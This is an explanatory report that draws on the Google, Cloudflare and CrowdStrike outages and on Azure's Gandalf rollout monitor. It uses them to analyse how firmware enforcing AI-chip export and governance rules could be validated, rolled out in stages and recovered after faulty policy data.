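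At about 10:45 on 12 June, California time, Google added a policy that accidentally contained blank fields. A customer's quota applies worldwide, so Google copies quota policies to all its regions almost instantly, and this one arrived within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to use a missing value. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a switch to turn off the new check, and they had used it in every region within 40 minutes of the start. Most regions then began to recover. In Iowa, one of the largest, recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes because the restarted copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. According to BTW Media, a trade news site, the incident lasted from 10:51 to 18:18 and affected more than 50 services. Google's status page ran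 on the infrastructure that had failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

Google identified several missing precautions. The new code did not handle errors and lacked a *feature flag*, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers. The restarting programs should also have waited for random intervals before retrying the database. Google promised to copy policy data gradually in future, even where the business would prefer to update it everywhere at once.

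### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and screens it for attacks. One of its products gives each visitor a score that estimates whether the visitor is a person or a bot. The machine-learning model that produces the score reads a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network, because bot operators change their methods quickly.

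On 18 November 2025 the file grew too long. Cloudflare engineers had changed the access permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the file requested a table's columns without specifying the database, so after the change it also returned columns from a second database, and the file contained duplicates. Cloudflare's software had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the new file exceeded 200, the software stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The published figures do not fully explain how the file exceeded the limit, since doubling 60 features gives only 120.

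The errors began at about 11:20. For a while the network recovered and failed every few minutes, because only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on where it ran. The engineers first suspected an attack. At 14:30 they sent out an earlier version of the file, which ended the main disruption after 3 hours 10 minutes, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan from December, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, which does not match these times.

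Unlike Falcon, Cloudflare's software did check the length of the list before using it. But the programmer had assumed the list would never be too long, so the program halted when the check failed. An older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as bots, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. Cloudflare's first remedy was to check the files it generates as strictly as files from its users.

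*Code Orange* supports the argument about labels better than CrowdStrike's account does. Cloudflare released new software in steps, starting with its employees' traffic, but admits it had not done the same for configuration changes. Like CrowdStrike, it gives speed as the reason, but it adds that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

Another configuration change caused a second outage 17 days after the first, before Cloudflare had finished the repairs. Cloudflare (2025) reported on 5 December that engineers had switched off an internal testing tool through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They used a *kill switch*, which disables a misbehaving rule. Cloudflare had used it many times, but never on a rule of this type, and the code contained an error that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about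 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

Google ended its outage with an off switch, but using one can also cause an outage, as happened at Cloudflare. A manufacturer that builds a switch to turn off faulty rules on AI chips would have to test it on every kind of rule, because the instruction to turn off a rule is also policy data.

### What governance code would read

The CNAS security module and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would need several kinds of policy data besides licences. The mistakes in this table are invented examples of simple clerical errors.

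| Policy data | What the code does with it | Possible mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Reports or limits training runs above a certain size | Somebody enters 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ | The rule applies to runs a tenth of the intended size |
| Lists of permitted owners or locations | Compares the chip's owner or country with the list | An export from the regulator's database leaves out some records | Chips with lawful owners fail the check |
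| Timing parameters | Sets the longest round trip that counts as near a landmark server | Somebody enters 10 microseconds instead of 10 milliseconds | Only chips within 1.5 kilometres pass |
| Minimum version numbers | Rejects firmware older than the stated version | The number belongs to a version that is not yet available | Every chip counts as out of date |

In the third row, the intended limit of 10 milliseconds allows chips to be up to 1,500 kilometres away, and a limit a thousand times shorter reduces that distance to 1.5 kilometres. The regulator then receives thousands of false alarms if the code only reports violations, or the chips stop if the code enforces the limit.

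A rule-enforcing filter has already interrupted an AI service in this way. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Business customers received errors for 1 hour 58 minutes, until Google restored the earlier configuration. The models had not failed, but requests to them depended on the filter. Google then made validation compulsory before such changes go out.

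A badly formed list could disable only the chips whose owners obey the rules. Suppose a regulator publishes a signed list of permitted operators, and each exported chip checks it once an hour. The manufacturer releases new firmware that can also read a site code for each operator, so that a chip stops working if it is moved to another building. The release causes no problems, because the lists in use have no site codes and the new check therefore does not run.

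Then the regulator publishes its first list in the new format. Its staff enter a site code for operators with several data centres, and leave the field blank for operators with only one. The form they use allows this, and so does the program that validates the finished list. But the firmware reads a blank as zero:

```
record = permitted_list[chip.operator]
if record.site != chip.site:      # a blank site counts as 0
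    stop the chip
```

If an operator's only data centre is site 4417, a chip there compares 0 with 4417 and stops, even though the operator has broken no rule and the signature on the list is valid.

If 600,000 chips belong to such operators and check the list at random times, 10,000 stop every minute. Google, which found its fault quickly and had a switch ready, needed 40 minutes to turn off its faulty check everywhere. A regulator that acted as fast would withdraw the list after about 400,000 chips had stopped. A smuggler who had disabled the module on his chips would be unaffected, because those chips no longer read the list.

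### Checking the data before the chip acts on it

The regulator in this example validated its list, but the validator used the same definition as the form. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which two safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. CrowdStrike's validator failed this way because it relied on the same definitions file as the engineers who wrote the rules.

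A validator protects better when it is based on the code that will read the file. The manufacturer could generate the validator from the firmware's own reading routine, so that both treat a blank identically. Having a second team write the validator separately helps less than expected, because two teams working from the same unclear document can make the same mistake.

The manufacturer can also compare the definition with the code when it *compiles* the firmware (turns the source code into the form the chip runs). CrowdStrike began using such a check eight days after the outage. The check takes little effort and catches a wrong number of fields before the firmware reaches any chip. But it would miss the mistyped 10 microseconds, because only the value is wrong. It also cannot help chips that still run firmware from before the list's format changed.

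A check on the chip itself at run time can catch faults that the earlier steps missed. Cloudflare's outage shows that the programmer must also decide what happens when the check fails. By May 2026 Cloudflare had changed its software to reject a file it cannot read and keep the last good one. A chip could do the same with its list of permitted operators. This approach would have protected machines from all three faulty files, CrowdStrike's, Google's and Cloudflare's, if the software had recognised the fault. It would not protect the chips in the example, because their firmware accepts a blank as valid.

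In *fuzzing*, a program feeds software many random or slightly damaged files and records which ones make it crash. CrowdStrike already fuzzed new sensor versions before July 2024. It reported only after the outage that it had finished fuzzing the rules for named pipes and was extending the work to other rule types. A fuzzer finds faults only in the code it exercises. It would have missed the July fault if the test program had supplied 21 made-up inputs, as the definition specified, instead of calling the real sensor code, which supplied 20. Fuzzers also look mainly for crashes, so they could miss a fault that makes a chip wrongly stop computing without crashing.

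Testing each new file in the real interpreter avoids these gaps, and CrowdStrike now does this for every rule. But a large fleet runs many versions of the interpreter. In November, the newer version of Cloudflare's software failed and the older one gave wrong scores. In December, only the older version failed, and only for customers with a particular set of rules. A chip maker would need test chips of each generation, with each firmware version still in use. The test chips would also have to resemble customers' chips. In the example, a laboratory chip registered to an operator with several sites would pass the test.

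In addition to checking a list's format, a regulator could test its effects. Before publishing the list, it could run the firmware's decision code against its register of chips and count how many lawful chips would stop. An error that would stop 600,000 of them would be easy to notice. But the regulator could not rely on capping every list at a fixed number of chips, because it might one day need to stop many at once.

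### eBPF, and a verifier that crashed

Linux, which runs most AI servers, has a facility called *eBPF* (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) that lets an administrator load a small program into the running kernel without installing a driver, for example to record every network connection. Linux automatically checks the program before running it.

Before an eBPF program can run, a part of the kernel called the *verifier* follows the paths the program could take and tracks the values each variable could hold. It rejects the program if any path could read memory out of bounds, run forever or call a kernel function that is not on an approved list. A program that might fetch entry 21 from a list of 20 would not load. eBPF therefore looks like a way to prevent failures like the July outage, and CrowdStrike's Falcon for Linux can run on it.

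Yet Falcon's eBPF program set off a crash on Linux in 2024, separately from the July outage. Red Hat's *Kernel panic observed after booting* describes the crash. A *kernel panic* is the Linux counterpart of the Windows blue screen. On version 9.4 of the Linux that Red Hat sells to businesses, with kernels numbered 5.14.0-410 or later, an eBPF program could crash the machine. In the published log, the kernel failed about eight minutes after starting, when it tried to write to an address where there was no memory.

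The log that Red Hat published also lists the functions that were running when the kernel crashed. The kernel had called `bpf_prog_load`, which takes in a new eBPF program, then `bpf_check`, which starts the verifier, and then `do_check`, which goes through the program's instructions one by one. The crash therefore happened while the kernel was checking Falcon's program, before the program could run. The verifier should have accepted or refused the program without crashing, whatever it contained. The list does not identify the exact bug, but it suggests that the bug was in the kernel rather than in CrowdStrike's code.

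The verifier is itself privileged code, and it is large and complicated because it has to analyze every program that anyone might load. A fault in it has the same effect as a fault in a driver. One reported workaround avoided the verifier. In a Rocky Linux forum thread, *Crowdstrike*, a participant passed on a command that had helped someone else by switching Falcon from eBPF to its ordinary kernel driver, which the verifier does not check.

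Verifiers also change from one kernel version to the next. Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10* reports that after such changes, older Falcon sensors could no longer cut an infected computer off from the network. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor reporting 'Error (Contact support)' on RHEL 9.8* describes a similar problem with a competing product. After an upgrade, the sensor's eBPF program failed to load, and the sensor showed an error or went into bypass mode. These machines kept running, but with less protection.

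A hospital would want to know about such a loss and repair it, but the holder of a smuggled chip might try to cause it. If governance code ran as an eBPF program on the server, an operator could choose a Linux version on which it would not load. That is acceptable for reporting code if somebody notices that the reports have stopped. Enforcement code would be safer in the chip's firmware, where the manufacturer controls both the checker and the program it checks and can test them together.

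### Interpreters small enough to prove

*Formal verification* offers more certainty than testing, because it uses mathematics to show that a program behaves correctly for every possible input. For the part of a governance module that reads lists, the most useful statement to prove would be:

for every file *f* and every chip state *s*, the interpreter ends with "permit", "stop" or "reject file", and reads no memory outside *f* and *s*.

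CrowdStrike's automated tests covered 12 chosen cases. A proof that the code handles configuration files safely would cover all files, including those with blank fields, too many entries, or a pattern in a field for which the code supplies no input.

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are worth the effort. It cites a bug in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, that design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. It also reports that CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 per cent. But proofs take time and rare skills, and they get harder as programs grow. Falcon's interpreter has to match complicated text patterns against events on the whole machine. Code that looks up an operator in a list and compares two numbers is much simpler,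 which makes governance code a better candidate for proof than security software.

A proof still depends on the statement someone chose to prove. Bernardi and colleagues count configuration files as part of software, but note that verification mostly deals with programs. Given the faulty list of site codes, an interpreter that satisfied the statement above would read the blank safely, compare it with 4417 and end with "stop". A stricter statement could require the interpreter to reject any record with a blank. But no proof about the interpreter could show that the regulator had listed the right operators, or that the chip was really at site 4417.

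## Staged rollout: what it catches and what it misses

A faulty file can pass every check that its supplier thought of. A *staged rollout* limits how many machines such a file can reach. The supplier sends the update to a few machines, waits, and sends it to more only if the first ones still work. For example, a supermarket chain might install new till software in one shop on Monday and in ten more on Thursday. If the tills in the first shop freeze, the other shops keep selling.

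Engineers call each group of machines a *ring*. The first and smallest ring is the *canary*. *Bake time* is the wait between rings to see whether faults appear, and *promotion* means sending the update on to the next ring. An *automatic halt* stops promotion as soon as a measurement, such as the number of crashes, passes a set limit. It protects only machines that have not yet received the update, so the others still need repair or a rollback. That is harder on AI chips if nobody trusts the operator to carry it out.

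### The rings that followed the outage

CrowdStrike now stages its detection rules as well as its software. A new rule goes through canary testing and then out to successive groups of machines, called rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data from the machines, looking for crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false alarms. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the rule. The company described this process without giving ring sizes or waiting times, so outsiders cannot work out how rare a fault the process would catch.

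Microsoft has since required gradual updates from security companies in the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), a programme that gives makers of antivirus software tools and technical support for Windows. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out version 3.0 of the programme's terms. Members must release updates gradually, using rings, monitor the effects, and test how they would respond to an incident. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards.

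Microsoft excludes companies that fall short. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* quotes David Weston, Microsoft's vice president in charge of operating-system security: "If you can't meet the resiliency requirements, you can't be a partner". Weston told CRN in another interview that dozens of companies had met the requirements and others were still working on them. Microsoft was still admitting members in November 2026, when Splashtop (2026), a maker of remote-access software, announced that it had joined and cited its own safe deployment practices.

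Microsoft has not published any required ring sizes or waiting times. Its published membership criteria do include a non-disclosure agreement and yearly certification by an independent laboratory. *Microsoft AMDR*, which the security company WatchGuard wrote to demonstrate its compliance, describes one member's process. A WatchGuard update passes through an internal test channel, then a staging channel, then a channel called Friends & Family, which combines WatchGuard's own systems with a small group of customers, before it goes to everyone. A package that fails its automated tests cannot move on, and WatchGuard can pause a rollout if its programs fail to load on customers' machines.

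WatchGuard does not state the size of these groups or the length of the waits. It describes the channels mainly in connection with new versions of the product. It mentions signature files, its counterpart to CrowdStrike's detection rules, only in a passage on tampering. If WatchGuard sends those files out by a faster route, its staged rollout would not stop a failure like the one in July 2024.

Microsoft has also reduced the damage that a faulty update can do. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* reports that on 17 November 2026 Microsoft released a platform that lets security products for Windows 11 run in user mode. However, security companies do not have to give up their kernel drivers immediately, and IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that a security program in user mode can still freeze or apply the wrong rules. Weston called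 safe deployment "the most important thing you can do" in either mode.

### How many canaries are enough

Suppose that a defect shows itself on a share *p* of machines during the bake time. One canary, chosen at random, misses the defect with probability 1 − p. All *n* canaries miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reveals it is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

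To be 95 per cent sure of seeing the defect, the supplier needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small values of p the bottom is close to −p, so

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Share of machines that the defect affects | Chance that 1,000 canaries reveal it | Canaries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
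| 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |

The July 2024 defect was at the easy end of this range. It crashed nearly every computer that ran Windows with sensor 7.11 or later and received the file. Even if it had spared one such computer in ten, at least one of three canaries would have crashed with a probability of 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent. A machine crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, so a bake time of minutes would probably have been enough. But the canaries would have had to run Windows with sensor 7.11 or later, because the defect would not have appeared on any number of Linux computers.

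The defects that matter most for AI chips are harder to see. Suppose that new firmware wrongly halts 1 chip in 10,000. A canary of 1,000 chips has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, so the manufacturer will probably promote the update. The chance that at least one chip halts in a group of 20,000 is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86 per cent

If those 20,000 chips are training a single model together, one halted chip stops all of them.

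### Why one chip can stop 20,000

In each step of training a large model, every chip computes a change to the model's numbers from its own batch of examples. The chips then exchange their results and apply the combined change, and they cannot start the next step until the exchange is complete. A large model is also too big for one chip, so engineers divide it among many. When a chip halts, the others wait for its result, and the part of the model on that chip is lost. The job stops, and the operator has to replace the failed chip with a spare and restart from the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model.

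Suppose that the operator saves a checkpoint every hour and needs 15 minutes to restart. On average, a failure destroys half an hour's work and costs another 15 minutes, so the loss is

20,000 chips × 0.75 hours = 15,000 chip-hours

from a fault in a single chip.

Operators already tolerate many such failures. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, some for firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed some 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A training team can therefore absorb a few extra halts from governance code, at some expense. But a faulty update that doubled the number of interruptions would still be expensive, and the team might at first blame the hardware.

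Meta's figures also show why one halted chip in a canary group proves little. They amount to about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. A canary group of 1,000 chips that runs the update for a day provides 24,000 chip-hours, so the manufacturer should expect about 0.5 halts from ordinary faults. A defect that halts chips at random, on average once per 10,000 chip-hours, would add an expected 2.4 halts.

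If the manufacturer stopped the rollout at the first halt, it would miss the defect only about 6 per cent of the time, but ordinary faults would stop a good update almost 40 per cent of the time. Waiting for three halts would reduce the chance of stopping a good update to about 1 per cent, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the defect to about 55 per cent.

Governance code can largely avoid this trade-off. If the firmware records a reason whenever it halts a chip, such as "operator not on list", the manufacturer can count those halts separately from halts caused by failed memory or overheating. Crashes inside the governance code are harder to separate, because crashed code may not be able to record anything.

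For random defects like these, a longer test can make up for having fewer chips. A thousand chips running for 30 hours supply as many chip-hours as 30,000 chips running for one hour. Waiting doesn't help if the defect depends on the individual chip. For example, if a defect affects only a certain batch of memory and no canary has memory from that batch, a month of bake time will not reveal it.

### What Azure's rollouts caught

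Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), all but one of whom worked for Microsoft, measured how a system of this kind worked at Azure, the company's cloud service. The software, described in *Gandalf*, watched updates to Azure's infrastructure and stopped the bad ones. An update went through three test environments, called Stage, Canary and Pilot, before it reached production. It then went to a lightly used region, a busier region, one half of each pair of regions, and finally the other half.

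Azure made more than 300 deployments a day, and its machines also failed for reasons unrelated to any of them. Gandalf therefore had to work out which update, if any, had caused a fault. For each type of fault and each update, it counted faults before and after the update reached a machine and computed a score:

score = sum over four periods of w × log[(P − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1)]

B is the number of faults in the 72 hours before the update. P is the number after it, counted over the first hour, the first day, the first three days and the whole time since. The weight w for these periods is 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively, so faults soon after an update count most. If there were 4 faults before an update and 40 in the hour after it, the fraction is 37 ÷ 5, or 7.4, and the score is high. If there were 9 faults in that hour instead, the fraction is 1.2 and its logarithm is close to zero.

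Gandalf then checked whether at least 80 per cent of the machines with the fault had received the update. Finally, it used the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether to stop the rollout. A fast analysis took about five minutes, and a slower one, which used 30 days of data, took about three hours.

For updates to the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early between January and November 2018, and 92.4 per cent of its alerts were correct. Of the suspicious rollouts it found, it stopped 99.2 per cent before they reached production and the rest early in production. Li and colleagues also report 100 per cent *recall* (the share of real faults that a detector catches), but they define this as the absence of high-impact outages from bad rollouts, so smaller faults could have escaped without lowering the figure.

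Gandalf's published recall for the services that manage Azure, 99.8 per cent, is too high on the usual definition. Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional rollouts and raised 39 alerts, 2 of them false, and it missed 2 real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, a recall of 94.9 per cent. The published figure fits 2 misses among some 1,200 rollouts, most of which had no fault to find. Catching 95 per cent of faults is still impressive, but a regulator who relied on the published figure would expect Gandalf to miss one fault in 500, when it missed about one in 20.

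Gandalf also cut the average time to update the whole production fleet by more than half. Previously, release managers had collected evidence from many sources and sought approval from other teams by email. But people could still overrule Gandalf. In one case it halted an update in the Canary environment because another component had begun to fail. The team responsible for the update insisted that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let it through. The team found that its update was the cause only after Gandalf halted it again in Pilot.

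These 2018 results come from machines that Microsoft owned and whose reports it could trust. CrowdStrike and WatchGuard describe their rollout rings without saying how many faults the rings have caught.

### What the rings miss

Some faults take longer than the bake time to appear. Li and colleagues describe an update to Azure's network software after which machines in the Canary environment crashed between 24 and 72 hours later. The update was supposed to install new firmware and drivers on network cards, but the firmware script missed one hardware revision, leaving those cards with old firmware that conflicted with the new driver. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update because it monitored for days, whereas a ring that promoted the update after an hour would have missed them.

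The same mistake is possible with accelerators. A manufacturer sells a chip for years and changes its boards, memory suppliers and cooling during that time, while a laboratory tends to have the newest versions. Li and colleagues found that incompatibility with older hardware or software was among the most common faults Gandalf caught.

Testing recently failed to protect some uncommon Windows devices. After Microsoft's monthly update in September 2026, some USB headsets and audio interfaces that follow an old standard stopped working. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reports that the October update fixed only some of the symptoms and that the full fix came on 10 November.

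Settings can also differ from place to place. In Azure's last example, a storage service passed all its test environments and failed only when it reached a late production region in the south of France, where another component had introduced an incompatibility. Because the rollout was still going region by region, the failure affected only three customer subscriptions.

Staged rollout misses defects that appear only on a date after the rollout ends. Suppose a firmware update goes to every chip between October and December and contains a new export rule that takes effect on 1 January. If the code that applies the rule has an error, every ring looks healthy for three months, and then all the chips fail within the same hour. More canaries would not help, and a longer wait would help only if it ran past New Year. To catch the error earlier, the manufacturer would have to set the clocks forward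 on its test chips and run them through every date that matters. Expiring licences raise the same problem regularly.

A staged rollout also misses faults in code that nothing has used yet, as Google found with its quota check in 2025. The policy data that activates a new check therefore needs its own staged rollout.

Other faults show up only on a full cluster. If a security check pauses each chip for 50 milliseconds once a minute, at random times, it takes up less than a tenth of a per cent of each chip's time, and no test on a few chips would show a problem. But if 20,000 chips train a model in one-second steps, more than 300 of them pause during each step while the others wait. Every step takes about 50 milliseconds longer, so the job runs about 5 per cent slower, as if the operator had lost 1,000 chips. Pausing all the chips at the same moment would cut the slowdown to less than a tenth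 of a per cent, but the manufacturer has to discover the problem first, and a test on a single rack will not reveal it.

A verifier can also fail under load. If 20,000 chips restart and request fresh attestations at once, a server that easily handled a thousand canaries may be overloaded, as Google's database was in Iowa.

### The case for going faster

While a security update moves through its rings, machines in the outer rings still have the vulnerability it fixes. The update can also help attackers find that vulnerability, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

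Attackers are getting faster at comparing an update with the version it replaces. IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* summarises Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2026, which puts the median time between a vulnerability's appearance and its exploitation at well under 24 hours. Microsoft expects a record of about 72,000 catalogued vulnerabilities this year. Its security testers conclude that the deciding factor is how fast a patch reaches every system, because AI tools turn the difference between two versions into a working attack ever faster. The median presumably covers only exploited vulnerabilities, which are a minority, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells tools that speed up patching. Even so, a three-week rollout looks slow when an attack can take a day.

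The number of fixes is growing too. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery*, Microsoft warned in July 2026 that each of its security releases would contain more fixes because it now uses AI to search Windows for flaws. @IT counted 1,093 in the November release, the third month in a row with about a thousand. A company that spends weeks observing each release on a small group of machines before wider rollout will receive the next one before it finishes.

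In July 2024, CrowdStrike could have argued that its update was too urgent for a staged rollout. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes an early company statement that the new rules targeted "newly observed, malicious named pipes" used in attacks. Some security researchers linked the rules to a new release of Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. CrowdStrike's later review, however, said the rules were meant to collect data on possible new techniques. Even if the need was urgent, releasing the rules to a small first group of machines and waiting an hour would have delayed protection for the rest by only that hour and very probably exposed the fault.

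The main reply to the case for speed is that most of the benefit of a staged rollout comes early, with little delay. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour of an update. Azure kept its monitoring even for its most urgent repair, in early 2018, when it had to protect millions of machines quickly against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. For that rollout, the engineers made Gandalf, the monitoring system, much more sensitive and accepted more false alarms, because they had enough people to investigate each one.

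Machines waiting for a patch can also be protected in other ways. In November 2026 Microsoft presented Vulnerability Shielding, a feature of its Defender security software that temporarily restricts machines that lack a patch. According to Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables*, the feature can limit network connections or permissions, tests the likely effect against 90 days of real activity, and removes the restrictions once the patch is in place. It is still in preview, and the preventive part so far covers only one class of flaw on servers. The restrictions can also break things, so they need testing too.

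For governance code, a regulator can sometimes do the equivalent outside the chip. Suppose researchers find a way to fake a chip's location on old firmware. Attestation shows which firmware version a chip runs, so until the fix arrives, the verifier can treat location reports from chips running the old version as doubtful and ask the operator for an inventory.

### What early rings give away

Staging creates another problem for governance code, because the people it is meant to catch may read the update before it reaches their chips. A smuggler could buy access to a chip in an early ring, or know somebody who works for an operator in that ring. If the update adds a stricter location check, he can learn how it works and move his chips, copy the old firmware or cut the connection before the check arrives. If the update closes a hole he did not know about, he can exploit it on every chip that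 has not been updated.

The warning that a staged rollout gives violators matters more when a violation does its harm quickly. If the rollout takes three weeks, that is about 1 per cent of the five-year working life in which a smuggled chip could be caught, so the warning does little harm to enforcement. But if a developer is secretly training a model above a legal limit, and the run lasts 54 days as in Meta's account, three weeks is nearly 40 per cent of it. The warning does not help an operator who can already block updates, since he would not install the new version anyway.

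Encrypting the firmware would keep outsiders from reading it, but they could still observe how an updated chip behaves. A better protection is to put sensitive details in the policy data instead of the code. The manufacturer can release a general location check slowly, in rings, and deliver the sensitive threshold later and faster. The threshold file would still need a canary stage, as the examples of faulty policy data show, but that stage could last about an hour.

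When code enforces rules, the manufacturer can also run a new check on the whole fleet in *dry-run* mode, in which a chip records that it would have stopped but keeps working. In a fleet of a million chips, a check that wrongly stops 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 reports, and no training job would fail. A regulator could compare those reports with its register and find the mistake. A dry run catches wrong decisions but doesn't prevent crashes, because a check that crashes the firmware does so in either mode. It also gives evaders the longest notice of any rollout method, so it suits rules that are already public, such as a list of permitted countries.

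### A ring plan for accelerators

In this example, 100 operators hold a million accelerators at 400 sites, with an average of 2,500 chips per site and 72 per rack. The manufacturer wants to send out new governance firmware in about three weeks. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last column applies the rule of 3 ÷ p to all the chips updated so far.

| Ring | Chips added | Bake time | Rarest defect that the rings so far would reveal with 95% confidence |
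|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's laboratory | 2,000 | 2 days | 1 chip in about 670 |
| Volunteer operators | 10,000 | 3 days | 1 in 4,000 |
| One rack per site | 28,800 | 3 days | 1 in about 14,000 |
| One site per operator | about 243,000 | 7 days | 1 in about 95,000 |
| All other chips, in daily batches | about 718,000 | 6 days | |

The laboratory ring includes chips of every generation and board revision still in use, some with their clocks set forward. It is the only ring where a failure doesn't affect customers, so the manufacturer should run its harshest tests there, such as cutting the power halfway through an update.

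Volunteers supply real workloads, but they are not a random sample, because an operator who volunteers probably maintains its machines well and has staff to spare. Weston told CRN that Windows rings likewise need the right distribution of hardware and places. If no volunteer owns the older chips, the manufacturer should pay somebody who does to take part. The three-day bake time would have been just long enough to catch the network fault at Azure.

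Updating one rack at every site tests the update against each operator's own settings. In the earlier example, a regulator's list with blank site codes would have stopped up to 600,000 chips. If the regulator sent the list through this ring first, at most one rack per site would stop. The ring also brings the total to 40,800 chips, which gives about a 98 per cent chance of revealing a defect that affects 1 chip in 10,000.

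This ring holds less than 3 per cent of the fleet, but if each rack in it is part of its site's largest training job, a bad update could stop the largest job at every site on the same day. Operators should therefore give these racks other work during the wait. Microsoft similarly advises companies that use Defender to put their less valuable machines in the earlier rings. However, the racks then no longer test the update under the work that matters most.

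The ring that updates one whole site per operator gets the longest wait, because it is the first in which thousands of updated chips train together. Some of the chosen sites have to be large, because a fault that appears only at 20,000 chips will not show at 2,500. An operator with a single site would put all its chips at risk by updating the whole site, so it should update half the site or wait for the last ring.

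Microsoft monitors performance, false alarms and reliability in each Defender ring before releasing an update to the next. The equivalent measures for accelerators would be halts with a recorded reason, crashes, training step speed, and failed attestations. The manufacturer must also count chips that have stopped reporting, since a chip that crashes during startup cannot report the crash. Some chips don't report for unrelated reasons, such as a firewall, so the useful measure is how many reported before the update and no longer do.

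For an urgent repair, the manufacturer could keep the same rings and shorten the waits to 2 hours in the laboratory, 4 with volunteers, 6 for the racks, 12 for the sites and 24 for everyone else. The whole fleet would have the repair in 48 hours. The racks alone would still run for over 170,000 chip-hours, more than enough to reveal a defect that halts a chip once per 10,000 hours, but faults that take three days to appear would reach the whole fleet undetected.

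If a rollout halts automatically when canary chips fail, an operator who dislikes a new rule could stop it for everybody by making its canary chips fail on purpose or by reporting failures that never happened. CrowdStrike does not face this problem. The manufacturer could refuse to halt until similar failures appear at three unconnected operators, or until its laboratory reproduces one. But then a real fault that affects only one operator's equipment would not stop the update, and that operator would have to persuade the manufacturer that the failures had happened.

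## Rollback and recovery when the operator is not trusted

When a manufacturer halts a bad rollout, the machines that already have the update still need repair. In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but repairs took much longer because many computers crashed at each restart before they could connect and download a good version.

### Repair by hand

A technician could break the loop by starting the computer in *safe mode*, in which Windows loads only the drivers it needs for basic operation. Falcon's driver did not load, so the technician could open Falcon's folder, delete the file whose name began with C-00000291, and restart normally.

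Disk encryption slowed this work. Many companies encrypt their computers' disks so that a thief cannot read them, and Windows may then require a 48-digit recovery key, different for each computer, before such a repair. If the keys were on a server that had also crashed, technicians had to repair that server first.

Some computers recovered after repeated restarts. If the network connection came up shortly before the driver crashed, the sensor had a chance to download the corrected file, so staff restarted these machines until the download succeeded.

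If each repair takes a technician 15 minutes, a hospital group with 5,000 crashed computers and 25 technicians would need 50 hours of continuous work.

Silicon UK's *CrowdStrike CEO* reported that on 25 July, six days after the crash, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were back online. He was presumably comparing the number of sensors online with the number before the update, as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) did for the figure of 99 per cent on 29 July. TipRanks, a financial news site, instead took the 97 per cent to be a share of the sensors that had gone offline.

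The two readings give different estimates of how much work remained. Suppose, for illustration, that CrowdStrike had sensors on 25 million Windows computers and that 8.5 million of those computers crashed. If the 3 per cent missing on 25 July was a share of all sensors, it would be 750,000 computers, or about 9 per cent of those that crashed. On TipRanks's reading, it was a share of the crashed computers, and only 255,000 would have remained.

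### Repair over the network: Quick Machine Recovery

Microsoft has since added a way for Windows 11 to download a repair when the main system won't start. According to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, after several failed starts the computer opens the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system. It then connects to the internet by cable or supported Wi-Fi and checks Microsoft's servers for a fix to a known, widespread problem. If one exists, the computer applies it and restarts. If the fix fails, the computer returns to the recovery environment and tries again, according to *Enable or Disable Quick Machine Recovery in Windows 11*.

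In July 2024, Microsoft could have used such a system to send computers an instruction to delete Channel File 291. Microsoft would first have had to identify the fault and prepare the fix, and computers without a network connection would not have received it.

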